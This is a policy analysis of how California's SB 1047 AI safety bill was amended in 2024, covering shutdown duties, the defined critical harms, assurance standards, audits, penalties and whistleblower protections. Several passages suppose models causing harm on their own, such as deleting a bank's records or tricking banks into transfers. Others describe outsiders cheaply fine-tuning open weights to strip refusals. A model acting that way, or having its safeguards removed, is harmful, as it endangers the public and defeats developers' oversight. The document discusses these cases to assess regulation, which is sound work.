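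The new definition is much easier to read, and its test of who controls a copy is more sensible than the earlier test of how the user obtained a licence. Its wording is still loose in places. It introduces its three items with "any of the following", which could suggest that a developer able to stop only the training run has met the duty, though that cannot be what "full" means. Using "a developer" instead of "the developer" repeats the spring's mistake with "a person" on a smaller scale, because a copy downloaded by another company that trains covered models is also under the control of "a developer".

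The committee's amendments addressed only half of CalChamber's passage. They settled who had to be able to shut down a copy, but did not move responsibility for misuse from developers to users. In August, House Science Committee Democrats still said, in an otherwise separate criticism of the bill, that developers would have to add "kill switches" to their systems, although the bill no longer contained the wording that had justified the phrase.

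### A stranger downloads and alters the model

Suppose Company A trains a covered model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them and fine-tunes the model with 10^20 operations to remove its refusals, which costs $100 at one dollar per 10^18 operations. The table shows whether A must be able to shut down this copy and several others under a literal reading of each version of the bill, assuming A has no exemption.

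| Copy of A's model | Spring text | 5 June text | 20 June text |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A's own servers | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| The stranger's, on a home computer | Yes | No | No |
| The stranger's, on a rented cluster | Yes | No, because of the licence exception | No |
| A hospital's, under a negotiated licence, on a rented cluster | Yes | Yes | Only if A keeps control of it |
| A thief's, on a rented cluster | Yes | Yes | No |

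Under the 20 June text, usually nobody has to be able to shut down a downloaded copy of an openly released model. The person running it has usually done far less fine-tuning than the 3 × 10^25 operations that would make them a developer. If they rent a cluster, its operator needs a shutdown capability only for customers who use enough computing to train a covered model, and running a model takes far less. A model with 500 billion parameters needs roughly 10^12 operations to produce one token, so it would have to generate about 30 trillion tokens to use 3 × 10^25 operations.

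This gap did little to weaken the bill's safety protections in practice, because no developer could have met the spring version's shutdown requirement after openly releasing a model. Enforcing that requirement would have stopped companies from openly releasing non-exempt covered models. Some people concerned about AI risk might have welcomed this, but Wiener repeatedly said he did not want it.

### What company A still had to do

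Company A had to account for people like the stranger before releasing the model. Its tests had to consider modifications by outside experts, so A would have needed to try removing the refusals itself. It also still had to put reasonable safeguards in place against harm by derivatives, and to withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable.

Howard thought these remaining duties were the real obstacle. He wrote that a developer can build safeguards into a system, such as a filter on users' questions, but not into a model. To show how easily a model's behaviour changes, he described a version of Qwen 2, a Chinese open-weight model, that other developers had fine-tuned for about 0.03 percent of the original training time. The original called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, while the altered version called it a sovereign state. This is good evidence that outsiders can change what a model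 is willing to say with little training, but weaker evidence that they can add a dangerous skill that way, since the original model may well have learned both views of Taiwan from its training data.

Because of that difference, A still has some safeguards that would work after publication. For example, it could leave detailed material on pathogens out of the training data, so that a stranger would have to find it and teach it to the model. But training a model to refuse dangerous requests would count for little, because A would know that $100 of computing could undo it.

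One clause, which was especially ill-suited to open release, required the original developer to re-examine its safeguards every year, as reasonably necessary to ensure that users "cannot remove or bypass" them. Anyone with the weights can remove at least some safeguards, and the developer cannot update copies it does not control. The word "reasonably" would probably have protected the developer, but the drafters seem to have been thinking of models that run on a company's own servers. The developer also had to make the actions of derivatives traceable as far as reasonably possible, though tracing may be limited for a copy on someone else's computer.

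Howard concluded that no developer could publish a covered model, because anyone can adapt a published model for any purpose. But the bill did not require proof that a model was safe. A developer could publish a model if tests found no serious danger even after experts modified it. Howard's conclusion is much closer to the truth for a model whose refusals are the only safeguard against a dangerous ability. A company could perhaps offer that model through its own servers, where it can filter requests and close accounts, but it could hardly publish the weights without an unreasonable risk.

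## The harms the bill named and what developers had to show

A developer's main duties under SB 1047 depended on how likely its model was to help cause one of the catastrophes the bill listed. The list had the same four entries in March and June, but the June amendments changed what each entry covered and how sure a developer had to be that its model would not cause such a harm.

### The four entries

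The table combines the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the March text, the California Legislature's print of 5 June, and the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed for 20 June.

| Harm | March | 5 June | 20 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creation or use that results in mass casualties | Unchanged | Unchanged |
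| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | At least $500 million of damage | Unchanged | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage |
| A model acting autonomously | At least $500 million of damage from conduct that would be criminal if a human did it | Adds "the necessary mental state", and bodily harm, theft or harm to property | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a serious or violent felony |
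| Anything else | Threats of comparable severity | Grave threats of comparable severity | Grave harms of comparable severity |

The bill defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. Damage from several related incidents counted together, so a hundred linked attacks on hospitals, each causing $5 million in damage, would have reached the threshold. It did not define "mass casualties".

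In April the Chamber of Progress complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm" and many inconceivable ones. The first three harms the bill listed were much narrower. The complaint fits the fourth better, because a developer cannot design a test for a harm that nobody has named. Even so, that harm had to be as severe as the others. The trade association also called the threats imaginary. The Senate staff replied that leading researchers and the heads of the largest AI companies had publicly warned of them.

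Ari Kagan spoke at the June hearing for Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors (transcribed in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). He gave the loss of the state's electric grid and another global pandemic as examples of risks that current models did not pose but the next generation might.

### The request to drop the $500 million figure

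The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but told the Senate committee in April that $500 million was "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in early testing. It wanted the figure removed from the entries on cyberattacks and autonomous crime. It also asked Wiener to add property damage to the entry on weapons, which counted only casualties.

Testing a model cannot establish how much damage a real attack would cause. An evaluation might show that a model can break into a copy of a water company's control system, but whether an attack would cost $5 million or $5 billion depends on how many companies use the same system and how quickly they notice. Still, the bill needed some damage threshold if it was to deal only with catastrophes. Without one, a model that could help someone black out one office building for an hour might have counted as hazardous.

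The Legislature kept the figure in its final text of September, with a clause raising it in line with consumer prices from 2026. It also never added property damage to the entry on weapons. A radiological attack that closed a port for a year but killed nobody would therefore have counted only if a court found it comparable in severity to the other harms.

The Assembly fixed a related gap on 20 June by adding mass casualties to the two entries that had been limited to monetary damage. Under the earlier wording, a cyberattack that killed 300 hospital patients but destroyed little property did not meet the cyberattack entry and could qualify only under the last entry. The committee did not explain the addition or mention the institute's letter in connection with it, so we have little reason to treat it as a response to the letter's request.

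### Crimes committed by a model on its own

Most crimes require both an act and a state of mind, such as intent. The spring text covered conduct that would violate California's Penal Code if a human undertook it, but did not specify the human's state of mind. A company could have argued that its model had no intent, and that a human acting without intent would have committed no crime.

The 5 June amendments specified a human "with the necessary mental state". This probably widened the bill's scope, although the wording looks narrower. If a model managing a bank's records deleted them because of a fault, the new wording would compare it with a person who deleted them on purpose, so the lack of intent would no longer help the company.

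The requirement of bodily harm, theft or harm to property narrowed the entry only slightly, because most losses of $500 million involve property in some way. The main exception would be a purely financial loss, such as a fall in share prices after a model published false statements about a company. Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, expressly excluded a loss in the value of equity from damage to property, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis.

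The change of 20 June to "a serious or violent felony" had a larger effect, because California's lists of these felonies include murder, arson and robbery but leave out most theft and fraud. If a model tricked banks into transferring $600 million to accounts it had opened, the 5 June text would have covered this as an autonomous crime of the required size. The 20 June text would have covered it only if a court treated it as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or as a harm of comparable severity.

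The committee's analysis gives no reason for choosing these felonies. The September text instead covers any crime in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if the conduct results in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. This definition covers the theft again. SB 53 explicitly names theft, along with murder, assault and extortion.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

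Until 20 June, the bill listed the harms in its definition of "hazardous capability", which meant a model's capability to be used to enable one of them. It defined "critical harm" as any harm on that list. The Assembly committee's staff found the alternation between the two terms confusing. Their amendments moved the list into the definition of "critical harm", which now covered harms "caused or enabled by" a covered model or a derivative of it.

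The word "caused" mattered for autonomous conduct because the old definition described what people could use a model to do, which fits poorly when a model acts without instructions.

The new term also shifted the developer's assessment from what a model could do to the risk that it would cause a harm, which also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards are in place. A model that can explain how to culture a dangerous virus may still pose little risk if it runs on guarded servers, behind a filter that blocks nearly every request about it. Under the spring text, safeguards already counted at the point of release, but only after the developer had addressed the question of capability. The exemption for models without hazardous capabilities disappeared at the same time as the term changed, so nothing in the bill now depended on capability alone.

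The committee also deleted the sentence about capabilities that appear only after experts modify the model, leaving the safety protocol to cover them. It missed one use of the old term, so a protocol clause still dealt with models that people might use to "generate hazardous capabilities", a phrase the bill no longer defined.

### How much difference the model had to make

The bill treated a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This meant comparing an attacker who had a covered model with one who had only a library, the internet and weaker AI models. A covered model that merely repeated instructions found in a short web search would hardly have helped an attacker, but one that spent weeks correcting a novice's failed attempts to grow a pathogen might have enabled an attack that would otherwise have failed.

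On 5 June the Legislature amended the bill so that the comparison was with an attacker who had no access to a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". The attacker was therefore assumed to have access to exempt models. This made sense, because a model should not count as hazardous for giving help that a harmless model already gives. The attacker presumably still had no access to a dangerous model whose developer had wrongly claimed an exemption, because such a model did not "qualify".

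The Assembly committee's staff thought the test was too broad. They said the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The example fits the bill poorly, because under the version then in print the robot would have had to do $500 million of damage, which nobody could easily do with a knife.

A better argument for it is that the test assumed a person wanted the harm, and compared how hard it would be to cause with and without the model. If the model acts against everyone's wishes, there is no such person. For example, a model that runs a payment network might destroy its records unprompted. A technician with the right password could have done the same damage in a minute, so a developer could have argued that the harm was no more difficult to cause without the model, but that is irrelevant to whether the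 model was safe to put in charge.

### The exclusion for public information

Wiener and the sponsors told the staff that they had meant the test to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee replaced the test with an exclusion limited to that purpose. Critical harm no longer included harms caused or enabled by information that a covered model gave out, "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible".

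The replacement rule was narrower for actions but may have been broader for information. The next table applies both rules to three cases, assuming the resulting harm is large enough to be on the list.

| What the model does | Comparison test, before 20 June | Exclusion of 20 June |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats weapon instructions that a short web search would find | Does not count | Does not count |
| Collects and translates the steps from obscure published papers | Counts | Arguably does not count |
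| Carries out a cyberattack that the attacker could have run as easily with existing tools | Does not count | Counts |

In the second case, every fact in the model's answer is publicly accessible because anyone may read the papers, but a novice would never have found and combined them. This is troubling because the developer could have claimed the exclusion for exactly the kind of help that worries specialists in biological weapons. One could argue that the exclusion did not apply, since the assembled instructions are themselves information and nobody had published them in that form. The June wording did not settle the matter.

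The committee called its own solution imperfect and gave two reasons. First, advanced AI would in effect gain various protections that the internet has under Section 230, a federal law that largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. Second, the information online might have come from another advanced AI model. If company A's model devised a new way to make a toxin and a user posted it on a forum, company B's model could repeat it and the exclusion would apply. Company A might even have used the post to excuse its own model's later answers.

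Wiener promised to keep working on the exclusion. A separate July exclusion, for models combined with other software, restored a little of the old comparison because it depended on whether the model had materially contributed.

The public-information clause changed again in August, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a page on the bill's campaign website. In the September text, the information has to be "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. The reference to an ordinary person addresses the problem of obscure papers, and the limit on sources addresses much of the problem of AI-written posts. SB 53 went slightly further in 2025 by requiring the information to be available "in a substantially similar form", which makes it harder to argue that scattered facts are equivalent to finished instructions.

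The August amendments also changed harms "caused or enabled" by a model to harms "caused or materially enabled" by it. According to the campaign's overview, a developer would not be responsible for a dangerous modified model if the attacker could just as easily have built one from scratch. This test is close to the comparison the Assembly committee had removed in June.

### Excluding a possibility and giving reasonable assurance

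On 5 June, an amendment replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance" as the standard for the exemption. The definition specified only that the new standard did not mean full or practical certainty, so it limited how much confidence the bill could require but set no minimum. Auditors use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence.

The two standards differ most for a developer whose tests find nothing. Imagine that a company hires experts to turn its new model into a tool for making biological weapons. They make 300 separate attempts, using different training data and software, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be

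(1 − *p*)^300.

If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of clean results is about 5 percent, so the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. But if *p* is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 74 percent, so clean results don't rule out a success rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, if the company published the weights and 1,000 strangers made similar attempts, about one would succeed.

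The company has therefore not strictly excluded the possibility, and no realistic number of tests would let it do so. Its experts also cannot try methods that nobody has invented yet. Under the spring wording, it would have had to rely on the word "reasonably" and argue that the remaining possibility was too small to worry a sensible person. An opponent could have answered that the bill also required a margin for safety, and that a sensible person worries about small chances of mass casualties.

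Under the June wording, the company could support its claim without testing every possible modification, because the definition required less than practical certainty. It would still need a reason to think that the untested modifications resembled the ones it had tried. For example, it might show that the model contained almost no information about virology, so anyone who wanted to use it to make a weapon would have to supply that knowledge. The same test results would give much weaker assurance if the model contained detailed knowledge of virology and the experts could not explain why the 300 attempts had failed.

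The 5 June change thus made the standard easier to meet, though how much easier would have depended on the courts. Senate staff had warned in April that "reasonableness" appeared in so many of the bill's standards that it could be hard to interpret, and Wiener had promised to work on this. The new definition is consistent with that promise but does little to address the concern, since it left courts to decide how much assurance was reasonable.

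The 20 June amendments changed what developers had to give reasonable assurance of. With the exemption gone, the standard applied only to the safety protocol, which had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model or derivative posing an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm. The amendments also dropped the references to coming close to a hazardous capability and to a margin for safety. A developer no longer had to show that its model lacked a hazardous capability. It could instead point to filters on its servers or argue that some remaining risk was acceptable.

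Before 20 June, a developer that could not meet the standard for the exemption could still train its model under a protocol that relied on safeguards. The amended bill required every developer of a covered model to have a protocol that met the new standard, and would have made it illegal to train one without such a protocol.

By September, "reasonable care" had replaced "reasonable assurance". Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases and concerns what a person did. The company with 300 failed attempts would have had to show that it tested as a careful developer would, which is easier than showing how much confidence the results justify.

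### From implementing guidance to considering it

Before training, a developer without the exemption had to "implement all covered guidance", the bill's term for outside advice. After the cuts of 16 April, covered guidance consisted of industry best practices and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Frontier Model Division.

The shorter list did not resolve CalChamber's complaint, as summarised by Senate staff, that the language on covered guidance was unworkable. The word "all" remained, and industry best practices included the precautions and testing procedures of "developers of comparable models". Read literally, this could have made the most cautious company's practices legally binding on its competitors. If one company kept its weights on machines with no internet connection and another let outside researchers test its model over the internet, a third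 could hardly have done both.

On 20 June the Legislature deleted the concept. Developers now had to "consider" applicable guidance from the Division, the federal institute and "other reputable standard-setting organizations" when carrying out their duties. A company could depart from a recommendation it decided did not suit its model, though it would have been wise to record why. The guidance no longer included what competitors did, but the yearly review of the safety protocol still had to take account of industry best practices.

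Wiener told the Assembly committee that he accepted "the removal of covered guidance", according to CalMatters' transcript. The staff marked the deletion in their analysis but did not explain it. The evidence for CalChamber's influence is that the change matched its complaint and that Wiener had promised in April to find a better balance. This evidence is reasonable, though weaker than for the exemption, where the staff quoted CalChamber as their reason.

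CalChamber representative Ronak Daylami told the hearing that the committee's amendments were "the most substantial changes to the bill to date" but did very little about regulatory uncertainty and unworkable requirements.

### From "refrain" to "shall not"

Under the version in print at that hearing, developers without an exemption had to "refrain from" releasing a covered model while an unreasonable risk remained. The committee's staff looked up "refrain" in Merriam-Webster, which mentions keeping oneself from following a passing impulse. They concluded that the bill arguably did not ban releasing a dangerous model and only required developers to try their best not to.

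The earlier wording seems to have been a prohibition already, because it put "refrain" in a list of things that a developer "shall" do. The Senate staff read it that way in April. The new wording leaves less room for dispute. Under it, a developer "shall not" use a covered model commercially or publicly, or make it or a derivative available for such use, if there is an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable a critical harm".

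The redrafting also closed a gap that the staff do not mention. The old clause on release covered only the risk that "an individual" might use the model's hazardous capabilities, while the parallel clause on training added "or the covered model itself". A developer that expected its model to cause a catastrophe unaided had to refrain from training it, but the release clause, read literally, did not bar the developer from releasing it. From 20 June the ban on release covered harm by the model itself as well as misuse by a person.

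At the hearing, Wiener said the bill targeted "not a remote or theoretical risk, but a concrete risk" of catastrophe. The bill used the word "unreasonable", and a remote risk can still be unreasonable. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic is remote, but few people would call it reasonable for a company to take that chance with a commercial product.

The ban survived the July amendments. The official summary in Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener* still refers to an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. That summary appears to describe the 3 July text, because it starts outside audits in 2028. The September text changed the wording to a risk that the model "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. This matters for a company that keeps a dangerous model behind good filters, because the model can still enable harm if somebody gets past them. Under "can",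 the company would have had to argue that the model's abilities should be judged with the filters in place, whereas under "will" it could argue that an attack was unlikely.

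## The regulator, outside audits and penalties

The spring text of SB 1047 made two bodies responsible for checking whether developers met its standards: the Frontier Model Division, which could advise but not impose penalties, and the Attorney General, who could sue developers. On 20 June the Assembly amended the bill to put a board above the Division and require outside audits from 2028. The amendments of 3 July gave the state's Labor Commissioner a role in enforcement and widened the protection for whistleblowers.

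### The Frontier Model Division in the spring

The March text placed the Division in the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's computer systems. According to the California Legislature's analysis for the April hearing, the Division would review developers' annual certifications, publish anonymized incident reports, write guidance and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It could not license a model, inspect a company or impose a fine.

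The Division's guidance still had some force. Under the version that reached the Assembly committee in June, developers without an exemption had to implement the guidance, write safety protocols that met any further criteria in it, and include in their annual certifications any other useful information the Division asked for. The Division could therefore have added to developers' duties without new legislation.

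It also had to describe which AI incidents would probably amount to a state of emergency and what the Governor could order in response. One advisory committee would advise the Governor on when to proclaim such an emergency. Another would write evaluation guidelines for developers of harmless open-source models and suggest incentives for those developers, such as tax credits.

Under the March text, the Division would run confidential meetings where developers could share safety practices without breaking antitrust law, and would give the Legislature technical advice on AI bills. Neither task appears in the California Legislature's print of 5 June, even among the deletions, so both had been removed by 16 May. The meetings might have been useful, because the bill could hold a company responsible for overlooking a danger that only a competitor had found.

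The Division would charge developers for filing certifications, up to the reasonable cost of its work, but could spend the money only after the Legislature appropriated it. The Senate staff thought only a handful of companies could afford to train a covered model, so each might have paid a large share of that cost. If the Division cost $5 million a year and five companies filed, fees covering the full cost would average $1 million per company.

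### A board above the Division

On 20 June the Assembly moved the Division from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the department. The Division would answer to a new Board of Frontier Models instead of the department's director.

The board would have five members from 1 January 2026. The Governor would choose one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia, and the Senate would have to confirm all three. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would choose one member each, from any background. The Governor could also appoint an executive officer, with the Senate's consent, and dismiss that officer at will.

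Other amendments made the Division responsible for adjusting the computing thresholds and accrediting auditors. In the California Legislature's analysis for the hearing of 18 June, committee staff wrote that the Division would then decide both whom the bill covered and how strictly to enforce it. They wanted a board with varied membership to keep those decisions transparent and free of bias.

This is a good reason for having a board, since an office that can change its own jurisdiction needs supervision. It is a weaker reason for the move, because a board could have supervised the Division inside the department. The Division gained influence over who had duties and who audited them, but the staff's account omits that the same amendments reduced its influence over what the duties were. They let developers depart from its guidance after considering it, and removed its power to add criteria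 for safety protocols and items to the annual certification.

The proposed text set no terms of office or voting rules for the board, and left conflicts of interest to the state's general ethics laws. Those laws would have mattered most for the industry member, who might have worked for a company with a covered model. In its explanation, the committee refers only to its own amendments, so there is no reason to credit an outside critic with the board.

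### From optional accreditation to a compulsory certificate

The spring text required a developer to make sure its staff followed the safety protocol, partly by conducting audits, "including through third parties as appropriate". It also required the Division to set up a process for accrediting outside auditors, who could certify that a developer followed the Division's best practices. Developers did not have to hire these auditors, and by June the text expressly called the process "optional".

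In April, the Future of Life Institute had asked the Senate committee for a stronger measure, either letting the Division audit developers itself or requiring independent audits by third parties that the Division had certified. California Senate staff also suggested that Wiener might strengthen oversight, "perhaps through authorizing or mandating government or accredited third-party auditing", and thought independent audits might be critical because the technology was so complex. Wiener did not take up the suggestion in his own amendments of April and June.

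The Assembly committee added a requirement for outside audits. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available for commercial or public use. Models already on the market would have needed one too, because from that date the developer's annual certification had to include an auditor's certificate. A company that released a model in 2026 and filed its certification every March would therefore have needed an audit by March 2028.

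The committee also changed the audits so that auditors would confirm that a developer met the bill's own requirements, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Read literally, the change required auditors to judge whether a model's risk was unreasonable, which is much harder than checking whether a company ran the tests in its protocol.

The result is very close to the institute's second proposal, but the Assembly committee's staff described the amendment without saying who had wanted it. Their list of the bill's supporters also omits the institute, which was on the Senate's list in April. However, they quoted the Senate analysis at length and said they would not repeat its discussion, so they had almost certainly read both the institute's request and the Senate staff's suggestion. The idea probably reached them that way.

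The committee also deleted "as appropriate" from the clause on safety protocols, which may have brought some outside audits forward. A developer's audits apparently had to include third-party auditors, accredited or not, from the start.

Unlike the rule on updating the computing thresholds, the 2028 requirement had no fallback if the Division was late. If the Division had accredited no auditors by January 2028, or only one firm with a long waiting list, developers could not lawfully have released new covered models. Beyond leaving accreditation standards to the Division, the text did not address auditors' independence. Developers would presumably have chosen and paid their own auditors, which would have given auditors who wanted repeat business a reason to be lenient.

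### Checks by computing-cluster operators

Operators of computing clusters had to give the state their customer records on request, which could provide it with information that did not come from developers. Under the spring text, operators had to assess whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model, although the duty arose when a customer used enough computing to *train* one. On 20 June the Assembly changed the word to "train". It also replaced the yearly check on customers with a check before each further use of that much computing. A customer would now be checked twice for training two large models in one year, but only once for a single training run lasting eighteen months. The same amendments stopped tying the shutdown capability to emergencies.

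Operators also had to publish uniform prices and avoid anticompetitive discrimination, though they could give discounts to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers. The June amendments kept this rule, which Economic Security California Action defended by arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models.

### What a violation could cost

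A court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of a model's cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. The percentages did not change between March and June, but the cost to which they applied did. Until 5 June it was the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. Afterwards it was the cost of the computing used to train the model, at average market prices for cloud computing. (The Assembly committee's summary of 18 June still gives the old basis, although the version in print had replaced it.)

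If a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations when 10^18 operations cost one dollar, the computing is worth $200 million. If the company paid that market price and also spent $150 million on data and failed experiments, its development cost without salaries is $350 million.

| | Before 5 June | From 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| Cost used for the penalty | $350 million | $200 million |
| Maximum for a first violation | $35 million | $20 million |
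| Maximum for a later violation | $105 million | $60 million |

The change could have raised the maximum penalty for some developers. A company with its own efficient chips might have spent only $150 million in total, excluding salaries, on a model whose computing had a market value of $200 million. Its maximum penalty for a first violation would have risen from $15 million to $20 million.

The new basis is easier to calculate. Under the old one, a company and the Attorney General could have argued about whether a failed experiment, or a data set that two models shared, counted toward a particular model's cost. Wiener introduced the $100 million condition on the same day with almost the same formula, so the drafters probably wanted one measure of a model's cost for both purposes. There is no sign that a critic had asked for the change.

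A covered model had to use more than $100 million of computing, so the maximum penalty for a first violation was above $10 million, except possibly under the fixed fine-tuning limit of 20 June. A company that spent $30 million fine-tuning someone else's $200 million model would have faced a maximum of $3 million if only its own computing counted, or $23 million if the original computing counted too.

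These were modest sums for the largest companies. A penalty of $20 million is 4 percent of the bill's $500 million damage threshold, and a developer might accept it if an early release were worth billions. But the court could also award damages, including punitive damages, to people harmed. The penalty also did not require harm, so a company that reported a stolen model on the fifth day instead of within 72 hours could have owed it.

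Because a jury might have had to decide whether a developer had done enough, the bill required the Division to draft model jury instructions. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, could adopt or ignore them. The Division had to consider how rigorous the developer's protocol was, how it compared with those of similar companies, and whether following it fully might have prevented the harm. This last factor would have weakened the defence of a developer that had an excellent protocol but didn't follow it.

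### Court orders to delete or shut down a model

An order to delete the weights of a $200 million model would often have been worse for the company than the penalty. The California Legislature's 5 June text allowed such an order only in response to death or bodily harm, harm to property, theft of property, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. It did not allow deletion orders or civil penalties for violations before 1 January 2026, or damages for violations before 1 July 2025.

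The condition set no minimum amount of harm. A model that wiped one small firm's files would have met it, although a judge could still have refused the order.

The condition of harm or an imminent risk also applied only to "preventive relief", such as injunctions and deletion. Damages and full shutdown were in a separate paragraph without that condition, although both committees' summaries describe them as subject to it. Another clause barred courts from ordering a shutdown for a violation before 2026 unless the model presented an imminent threat. The drafters would hardly have needed that clause if every shutdown already required such a threat.

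### Perjury and the fear of prosecution

CalChamber's coalition told the Assembly committee that developers faced "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability". The criminal liability came from a requirement that developers certify certain statements to the Division under penalty of perjury. In California, it is a crime to knowingly certify something false and material under penalty of perjury.

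An officer who honestly certified that the company had complied would therefore have committed no crime, even if the model later helped cause a catastrophe, but certifying tests that the company had never run would have been a crime. CalChamber's phrase is accurate, but it could leave readers thinking that developers risked prison for building a model that others misused.

The worry was partly reasonable, because the officer had to certify compliance with duties defined by words such as "reasonable" and "unreasonable", and a prosecutor might have used an internal email expressing doubt as evidence that the officer knew the certificate was false. The 20 June amendments gave an honest officer some help, perhaps unintentionally, by requiring the annual certification to describe how the officer had verified compliance, which materials they had reviewed and which outside parties they had relied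 on.

None of the amendments up to July removed the perjury clause. In March the Senate staff mentioned it only for the safety determination before training, and the 16 April text extended it to the annual certification. The June amendments removed the exemption and its certificates, but the Assembly added a new certificate of compliance, due within 30 days of a model's first release and also under penalty of perjury. The law firm Orrick (2024) still lists that certificate in its July summary of the bill.

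### Whistleblowers before July

The spring text barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to report violations to the Attorney General, and from retaliating against those who did. Developers had to explain these rights to everyone working on covered models. The Attorney General could publish a complaint, or a summary of it, if that served the public interest.

By 5 June the definition of "employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who helped to assess or manage hazardous capabilities. Developers also had to run an internal process for anonymously reporting breaches of the developer's duties and misleading statements about its safety protocol. They had to update the person reporting every month and share the reports at least quarterly with directors and officers who had no conflict of interest.

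In early June, current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks. The Assembly committee's staff quoted the letter at the start of their June analysis, where they also noted that Wiener had agreed to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to expand the whistleblower provisions. The letter probably helped put the subject on the agenda, though the staff did not give it as the reason for Wiener's agreement.

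### The amendments of 3 July

According to Orrick, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's amendments let employees take their concerns to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment laws, as well as to the Attorney General. The duties towards whistleblowers applied to a developer's contractors and subcontractors as well as to the developer.

This extension mattered for outside testing. An employee of a small firm hired to test a developer's model might find that the model can help plan an attack on a water system, and want to tell the Attorney General. The firm might threaten to dismiss her for fear of losing its client. The 5 June text prohibited retaliation by "a developer", which the testing firm probably was not. The July text also prohibited retaliation by the firm.

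The amendments extended whistleblower protection beyond breaches of the bill. Employees could also report any AI model, covered or not, if they had reasonable cause to believe that it posed an unreasonable risk of enabling a critical harm. Someone working on a small model trained on pathogen data could have used this protection, even though the bill placed no safety duties on the model's developer. This partly answered the complaint that the bill ignored small but dangerous models.

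Orrick found it unclear whether the protection covered only models the developer had made or also those it merely used. The extension to other models also fits poorly with the June definition of critical harm, which counted only harms from covered models and their derivatives.

The July text allowed the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner to seek civil penalties and damages. In what Orrick calls "special cases", they could also seek orders to modify, shut down or delete a covered model or a derivative that the developer controlled. The earlier text named shutdown and deletion but covered modification only through a general phrase about other orders. Naming modification pointed judges to a milder remedy, such as making a company restore a filter on its servers instead of destroying the model. It is less clear why the Labor Commissioner, an employment official who would naturally handle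 retaliation, should ask a court to delete a model.

### Which of Wiener's June promises he had kept

The California Legislature's June analysis lists six subjects on which Wiener agreed to keep working with the committee. By 3 July he had acted on two of them, enforcement and whistleblowers. The whistleblower provisions clearly expanded, adding a place to report, binding more employers and covering more models. The enforcement changes mainly added a second enforcer and a milder remedy, so "restructuring" is a strong word for them.

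Wiener had made less visible progress on his other commitments. He had agreed to flesh out the board's structure and responsibilities, but Orrick describes much the same mix of members in July as the committee had proposed in June. The exclusion for publicly available information was still unsettled. It is unclear whether he had acted by then on his promise to place CalCompute in the state's university system instead of the Department of Technology. His last commitment, to clarify the bill's language and align its terms with industry standards, was open-ended.

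## What companies, researchers and advocates still objected to in July 2024

SB 1047 gained prominent opponents while Wiener and the Assembly committees were amending it. It had passed the Senate "without major resistance", according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a 21 June news report on the first public statement by Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and trains startups. Y Combinator warned in a letter that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". More than 140 AI startup founders signed the letter, according to Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, launched a campaign website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. In July Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

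Companies that had ignored the bill in the spring had a reason to read it after the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, because it was then much more likely to become law. The timing of their objections therefore does not show that the amendments made the bill worse.

### Who had taken a side

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 39 supporters and 19 opponents of the bill for its hearing on 18 June, two days before its own amendments took effect. Besides the three sponsors, the supporters include safety research groups such as Redwood Research, small AI companies such as Elicit, and the California council of the Service Employees International Union. Most of the opponents are trade associations, and some represent businesses outside AI, such as fuel retailers and land title companies. None of the largest AI developers appears under its own name.

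Four organisations took conditional positions. BSA, which represents software companies, and California Life Sciences opposed the bill unless it was amended. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance, would have supported it if it was amended. The committee's analysis does not record what amendments the last two wanted, so it does not show whether the June changes met their demands.

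In June CalChamber had credited the amendments with helping open-source developers, but it still listed SB 1047 as "Oppose" in a report on the status of bills at 3 July (CalChamber, 2024). Much of the report's description of the bill was out of date by then.

| CalChamber's July description | Text from 20 June |
|---|---|
| Developers must make a "positive safety determination" before training | Renamed in April and abolished in June |
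| Cluster operators must predict whether a customer intends to "deploy" a covered model | They assess whether the customer intends to "train" one |
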